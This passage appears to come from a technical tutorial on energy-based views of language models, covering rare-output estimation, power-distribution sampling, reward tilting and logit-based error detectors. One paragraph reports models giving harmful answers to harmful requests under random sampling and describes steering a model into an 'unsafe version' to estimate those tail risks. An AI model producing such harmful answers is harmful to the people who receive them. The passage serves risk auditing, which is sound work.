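Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out to measure such a frequency. They fixed a distribution p over inputs and asked how often a chosen token t would get the highest logit, making it the model's output at temperature 0. The method, importance sampling, draws inputs from another distribution q that makes this more common, then corrects for the change:

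P(output is t) = ⟨[p(x)/q(x)] · 1(output is t)⟩

where the average is over samples from q, and 1(·) is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every input that can produce the token.

In the 100-bit example, we can estimate the chance of 90 or more ones by drawing each bit as a 1 with probability 0.9, which is the Gibbs distribution at T = 0.455. More than half the samples then have at least 90 ones. A sample with exactly 90 ones has a weight of 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶, and each additional 1 divides the weight by nine. A thousand samples are enough to estimate the true value, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, with a standard error of about 7%.

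Tilting the sampling distribution too far makes the estimate unreliable. If each of 100 bits is a 1 with probability 0.99, nearly every sample has at least 90 ones, but strings with exactly 90 ones turn up only about seven times in 100 million draws. Those strings account for 89% of the probability being estimated, so a run of ordinary length misses most of it, and the samples don't reveal the error.

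Wu and Hilton tilted the input distribution in two ways. Their Metropolis–Hastings method uses the target token's logit, s_t(x), as the score:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s_t(x)/T)

One method replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient to choose likely replacements. The weight p(x)/q(x) equals Z exp(−s_t(x)/T), where the partition function Z is the average of exp(s_t(x)/T) under p, so the method also has to estimate Z. The other method avoids estimating Z by treating the positions as independent. It raises the probability of each token according to the token's average gradient contribution to the target logit, and recomputes those averages as q changes. Its weights can be computed exactly, but it can't represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must match".

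They compared these with two methods that don't search for an input that produces the token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. From 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD counts how many would produce the token. The simpler Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit.

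The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs were random sequences from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens or Python code ending in a colon. To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs per distribution. They chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited every method to 2¹⁶ model calls. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, since 2³² inputs produce a token of probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times.

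Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and the Gaussian method barely improved on a constant guess. The independent-token method did better on smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on larger ones, perhaps because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Searching for examples doesn't always work. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. No sampler will find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the inputs found, whereas methods like QLD might offer a new way to reduce rare failures.

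### Zeros, overestimates and the choice of loss

Wu and Hilton's ranking depended on how they scored the estimates. Their loss, for a true probability p and an estimate p̂, was

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4, while an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. The evaluation avoided infinite losses by passing each method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone auditing a real model would not have.

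In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the fitting and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same models and distributions, both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because their samples included no input that produced the token. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

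GA-AMLS divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁹, for example, can be split into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method starts with a population of final activations and scores each by the target logit minus the highest logit. It discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the survivors and moves the copies with Metropolis-adjusted Langevin steps that keep their scores at or above the current threshold. The threshold rises until the target token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates.

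With roughly equal penalties for over- and underestimates, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than GA-AMLS when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because QLD's estimates are biased upward. GA-AMLS is also biased, because it samples from a distribution that is fitted to the activations but treats their coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this distribution's poor fit in the tails.

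### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A chatbot that chooses its words at random can also give a rare answer to an ordinary prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

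To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from a mixture of the original and unsafe versions, and could switch to the original partway through an answer. Both versions give exact probabilities for every text, so the importance weights that correct for this sampling need no partition function. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. At that rate, the plain-sampling runs of 10,000 answers used for comparison would contain only about one harmful answer, so they can confirm the smallest estimates only roughly. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

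The unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the failure to do so under-coverage. If the original model's most likely harmful answers are rare in the samples, the few that appear get very large weights, and the estimate can collapse even when the samples contain many harmful answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reduce this risk by combining samples from several strengths of tilt, from none to strong, so that each covers part of the range. The partition functions of the tilted distributions are unknown, but the combined samples give a set of equations that determines them.

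## Language models: sampling whole texts by score

A language model gives an exact probability for every text it can generate, which an image classifier can't do for images. It handles a text as a series of tokens. From the tokens so far, known as the context, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its energy is a sum:

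E(x) = −log p(x) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂∣x₁) − log p(x₃∣x₁, x₂) − …

If the text answers a prompt, the prompt is part of every context.

With this energy, the partition function Z is 1 at T = 1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that normalising each next-token distribution also normalises the distribution over texts. Generating one token at a time therefore gives exact, independent samples without a Markov chain. If we change the temperature of whole texts or add a score from another source, Z becomes an unknown sum over every possible text.

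### Next-token logits that account for the ending

Suppose that a network gives each complete text a single score R(x), and the probability of a text is proportional to exp(R(x)). Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that a next-token model can always represent the same distribution. Split R into a sum of terms r(c, v), one for each token v added to a context c. (If R has no natural split, the last token can carry all of it.) The matching next-token logits are

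q(c, v) = r(c, v) + V(c + v), where V(c) = log Σ_w exp(q(c, w))

and c + v is the context after adding v. For the token that ends the text, V drops out and q equals r. We can then work backwards from the endings to the first token. V(c) turns out to be the log of the total weight of everything that could follow c.

Suppose only four texts are possible. Opening A has three continuations, each giving a text with weight exp(R) = 1, and opening B has one continuation, giving a text with weight 4. If the last token carries all of R, the first-token logit for each opening is the log of the total weight of the texts that begin with it, which is log 3 for A and log 4 for B. A therefore has probability 3/7, or about 0.43.

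Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token model and the best possible whole-text model reach the same loss on the same data. A perfect next-token model's probabilities must therefore take every possible continuation into account. This bears on the old complaint that training language models to predict one token at a time makes them short-sighted. However, the proof doesn't show how a network could compute these probabilities. The network has to compute the logit q from the preceding tokens alone, although q combines the immediate term r with a summary of all possible futures. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be much harder than scoring a finished text.

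Converting q to r takes only one subtraction per token, of V at the next context, whereas converting r to q requires summing over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. The guarantee for imperfect networks is loose. If every logit is within δ of its correct value, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is at most 2δ times the maximum length. For texts of up to 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01 per logit, this allows a divergence of 20, so probabilities could typically differ by a factor of e²⁰.

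Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on languages small enough to compute Z exactly. A transformer that scored whole texts and one that predicted the next token reached the same loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. Training has more room to fail on real languages. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training fails to teach planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the failure must come from not reaching the optimum, because the optimal next-token model already accounts for later tokens. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues raise the more practical objection that generation commits the model to one token at every step and uses the same computation for each, however hard the choice.

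### Two ways to lower the temperature

Most language models have a temperature setting, which divides the next-token logits by T at every step. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this doesn't sample whole texts at temperature T. The Gibbs distribution over texts at that temperature is p(x)^α/Z, where α = 1/T, which they call the power distribution.

Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then picks one of three continuations with equal probability. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues the same way. Each A text has probability 0.2, and the B text has probability 0.4. With α = 2, the per-token method squares each opening's probability, which gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. Sharpening over whole texts squares each text's probability and then sums the results for each opening, which gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for A and 0.16 for B.

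| Probability of starting with | Original model | Per token, α = 2 | Over texts, α = 2 | Per token, α = 4 | Over texts, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

As α grows, the per-token method eventually always starts with A, the likelier opening, while sharpening over whole texts eventually always produces the B text, the likeliest overall.

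In general, sharpening over texts gives the next token v a weight of

p(v∣c)^α × Σ p(rest∣c + v)^α

where the sum is over all ways to finish the text. The per-token method uses only the first factor. At α = 2, the sum is the chance that two independent continuations turn out identical, which is a third after A and certain after B. Sharpening over texts therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where a tempting early step can leave the model with only poor ways to go on.

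A highly probable text can still be bad. For example, the translation model's most probable output was often the empty sentence. Karan and Du rely on the empirical finding that a model's more probable answers to reasoning problems tend to be correct more often. They also found that a moderate α of 4 gave the best results on mathematics problems.

### A Metropolis sampler for whole texts

To sample from the power distribution, Karan and Du build up a text in blocks of 192 tokens:

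1. Extend the text by one block, using ordinary per-token sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with p(x)^α as the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The acceptance rule simplifies when the proposals use temperature 1/α. At each position, per-token sampling divides by the sum S = Σ_v p(v∣c)^α. The factors p(v∣c)^α appear in both the target and the proposal and cancel, which leaves

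A = min(1, Π S(new text) / Π S(old text))

with both products over the regenerated positions. In the example with α = 2, S for the second token is 1/3 after A and 1 after B. The chain always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A only one time in three. Per-token sampling proposes A 69% of the time, and the rejections bring its long-run share down to the correct 43%.

Karan and Du tested the sampler on three small language models. They compared the results with those of the same models after training on mathematics problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA has 198 multiple-choice science questions.

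| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Per-token, α = 4 | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
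| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The sampler comes close to reinforcement learning without any training, but most of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from simply lowering the temperature per token. Averaged over the nine rows, this adds about 14 points, and the Markov chain adds another 6.6. The sampler's largest lead over GRPO is nearly 60 points, for Phi-3.5 on HumanEval, but the GRPO model in that comparison had become worse at programming when it was trained on mathematics.

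The results on diversity are better evidence for sampling. Karan and Du gave Qwen2.5-Math several attempts at each MATH500 problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The sampler clearly beat GRPO on this measure. With many attempts it matched the original model, so it had not lost the less common solutions. GRPO's answers were heavily concentrated among the texts to which the original model assigns the highest probability.

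Because it repeatedly regenerates parts of the text, the sampler generates about Nn²/(4B) tokens to produce a text of n tokens, with N proposals per block and blocks of B tokens. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many as ordinary generation, and for the maximum length of 3,072 it is 40 times. Karan and Du estimate that the sampler takes about as much computation per problem as one pass of GRPO training with eight attempts at each problem. But training is done once, while the sampler repeats this computation for every answer. The table also omits a natural comparison, a majority vote among nine per-token answers, which would take about the same computation.

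Ten proposals per block are probably too few for the chain to converge when texts have hundreds of tokens. Accuracy rose by three to four points between zero and two proposals, rose by at most that much again between two and ten, and then levelled off. This plateau doesn't show that the chain has reached the power distribution, because the chain may have become stuck.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, trace both the heavy computation and the slow mixing to the random choice of position. The power distribution differs from the original model mainly at a few decision points where the model is uncertain. If one token has nearly all the probability, S in the acceptance formula is close to 1 whatever α is, so that position hardly affects whether the chain accepts a proposal. Regenerating from the middle of a predictable passage therefore achieves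 little. Their sampler finds uncertain positions from the next-token entropy, which the model's ordinary computation already provides. It skips predictable blocks and considers several candidates at once at the decision points. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), subtitled "Cutting at Decision Points", also modifies Karan and Du's sampler by changing where it cuts the text.

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two chains, a sharp one with a high power α₁ and a flat one with a lower power α₂. The flat chain moves easily between different solutions, and the two chains periodically propose to exchange their texts. By the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the exchange goes through with probability

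min(1, [p(flat chain's text) / p(sharp chain's text)]^(α₁ − α₂))

so the sharp chain always takes over a more probable text when the flat chain has found one. It can then reach a new solution without first passing through improbable texts.

### Rewards as energies

The score of a text can also come from outside the language model. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward r(x), such as a rating from a network that has learned human preferences, without moving too far from the original model p₀. They maximise

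J(π) = ⟨r(x)⟩ − β KL(π‖p₀)

where π is the new model, the average is over its texts, and β sets the penalty for moving away from p₀. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

π*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

This is a Gibbs distribution with the original model as the reference, the reward as the score and β as the temperature. The maximum entropy argument leads to the same formula, except that here the developer fixes β instead of the average reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives a proof, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the result as Bayesian inference, with p₀ as the prior and the reward as new evidence. The power distribution is the special case in which the reward is the text's log probability under the original model, log p₀(x), and β = 1/(α − 1). For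 example, Karan and Du's target at α = 4 is the optimum for this reward with β = 1/3.

The original model limits what the reward can achieve. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal model is right 96% of the time, but this falls to 2% if the original is right only once in a million attempts.

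Like any Gibbs distribution, π* does not change when the same amount is added to every answer's reward, so a reward network that has learned only which of two answers people prefer can still define it.

In practice, a trained model may be far from π*. The exact result assumes that the model can represent every distribution, whereas Blondel and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as an attempt to compress the Gibbs distribution into a next-token model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. A developer who stops early has no particular reason to expect the model to match the Gibbs distribution for a chosen β.

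We can also sample from π* without training the language model. In next-token form, following Blondel and colleagues, it is

π*(v∣c) = p₀(v∣c) · W(c + v)/W(c)

where W(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's ways of finishing c. Computing W exactly would again require every continuation. Karan and Du describe two samplers from 2024 that deal with this differently. One, by Zhao and others, learns to estimate future reward and uses the estimates to update a population of partial texts. The other, by Faria and others, works on machine translation and repeatedly regenerates part of a single text, accepting or rejecting the result by Metropolis–Hastings. Karan and Du's own method is close to the second, with the external reward removed.

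### Langevin steps over words

Earlier work tried to use Langevin dynamics to generate text that satisfies constraints on the whole text, such as including certain words or fitting between a given beginning and ending. Two systems from 2022, COLD and MuCoLa, added the constraints to the language model's energy and updated every position at once.

Since tokens are discrete, both systems needed a continuous stand-in. COLD replaced each token with a vector of adjustable logits over the vocabulary and converted the logits into words at the end, so the final words could fit the constraints less well than the continuous version had. MuCoLa moved the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and after each step replaced each vector with that of the nearest real token. This ensures that every vector matches a real token, but it can undo the step. If two tokens are a distance of 1 apart and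 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, noise alone moves a vector past the halfway point about once in 3.5 million steps. Larger steps do change tokens, but the gradient is as poor a guide between tokens as between DNA letters. Both systems also had to fix the length of the text in advance.

Later samplers mostly avoid these problems by evaluating only real texts. Some use gradients only to propose token changes, then correct the proposals with an accept/reject step. Others regenerate text with the language model, which makes the proposals fluent and lets their length vary freely, but requires generating many more tokens.

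### Logits as signs of a wrong answer

Energy has also been used to try to detect when a language model has made something up. Semantic entropy, the standard baseline, is computed by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero, even when they are all wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong on some datasets.

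They keep the groups but replace the probabilities with raw logits. For a group C among n sampled answers, their measure of uncertainty is

U(C) = (1/n) Σ_{x in C} (average of −z over the tokens of x)

where z is the logit of the token that the model chose. The tests used open questions in Chinese (CSQA) and English (TriviaQA). The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones, as a percentage.

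| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 |

Semantic entropy scores exactly 50 on questions with unanimous answers, because it gives every such question the same value. Almost any measure related to confidence would do better on these questions.

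Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare logits from two successive steps. When the model adds token v to context c, the spilled energy is

ΔE = V(c + v) − q(c, v)

The first term is the LogSumExp of all the logits at the next step, and the second is the logit of the chosen token. (The paper's definition has this sign when written in terms of energies and the opposite sign when written in terms of logits.) Minut and colleagues argue that the two terms should be equal, because both represent the energy of the same stretch of text, and that a difference indicates an error.

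The first test of spilled energy used sums of 13-digit numbers, with wrong answers made by adding a random amount to the correct one. Spilled energy reliably separated right from wrong answers, even when the error was between 1 and 10, and it did better than the logit alone. The models had not made these errors themselves, so the test shows only that the measure reacts to an inserted wrong digit.

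The main tests used the models' own errors on nine benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The table gives the average AUROC. The probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, and their figures are averages over training on each of the nine datasets in turn. The LogSumExp column uses −V, taking the lowest value among the answer's tokens.

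| Model | Probes | Logit | LogSumExp | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 Instruct | 64.2 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-3 | 62.8 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 65.6 | 63.4 | 71.1 | 77.5 |
| Mistral | 62.1 | 49.5 | 77.2 | 73.9 |

Spilled energy needs no training and has the best average for three of the four models. But probes trained on the same kind of question do better, averaging about 86 for LLaMA-3 Instruct. Spilled energy's scores also vary widely between tasks. For the same model, it scored 93.0 on one set of general knowledge questions and 47.7 on film reviews, slightly worse than guessing.

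The method also depends on finding the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of Italy. Measuring only those tokens raised the average AUROC by about 24%. Outside the answer, spilled energy is often high at punctuation and at the start of a sentence, where many tokens could reasonably come next. For open questions, a second language model picked out the answer. It succeeded on 87% to 94% of the examples from Mistral Instruct, and the team dropped the rest.

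### What the logit shift does to these signals

Both measures use raw logits, so, as with a classifier, they can change even when the probabilities don't. This happens when a function g(c) of the context is added to every next-token logit. Sampling from the power distribution and tilting by a reward use only probabilities, so the shift doesn't affect them. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this freedom to define an energy, and trains the model to make that energy meaningful, because ordinary training does not.

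For semantic energy, shifting the logits can reverse the effect of agreement. If chosen tokens have an average logit of 20, U is −20 when all five answers agree and −8 for a group of only two that agree, so agreement counts as a sign of reliability. Subtracting the LogSumExp from all the logits turns them into log probabilities without changing the model's behaviour. If the log probabilities of the chosen tokens average −0.5, U becomes 0.5 when all five agree and 0.2 when two agree, so agreement now counts against the answer. Ma and colleagues make logits comparable across steps by assuming that an ideal partition function, covering every possible next token in the real world, is constant, but next-token training does not enforce this.

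Spilled energy is Blondel and colleagues' r with the sign reversed, and r can take any value in a valid language model. A shift changes the spilled energy by g(c + v) − g(c). Each context has only one history, so we can choose g(c) to be minus the total spilled energy over the tokens leading to c. The shifted model gives every text, including wrong answers, the same probability as before, but its spilled energy is zero at every token before the end. A model therefore doesn't need zero spilled energy to model language correctly. The chain rule makes successive probabilities cancel, as Minut and colleagues say, but a logit equals the log probability of the text so far only up to a constant that can differ between contexts.

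We can separate the part that training controls from the part that it doesn't:

ΔE = −log p(v∣c) + V(c + v) − V(c)

The first term is the improbability of the chosen token, and a shift can give the other two any values. Those two terms may still carry information in the networks tested, since initialisation and weight decay constrain the shift, and the measured AUROCs are valid regardless of the explanation. But a signal that depends on V may not carry over to a network trained with a different recipe, and it already varies between tasks. For LLaMA-3 Instruct, the LogSumExp column's average of 62.9 combines 97.6 on one benchmark with 14.4 on another, where the score mostly ranks examples in the wrong order.

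The obvious control is the log probability of the same answer tokens, which no shift can change. Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only baseline, and the main comparison by Minut and colleagues includes the raw logit but not the log probability. If log probability detected errors equally well, V would add nothing. If it did clearly worse, the free part of the logits would contain information about errors, and the next step would be to find which part of training produced it.
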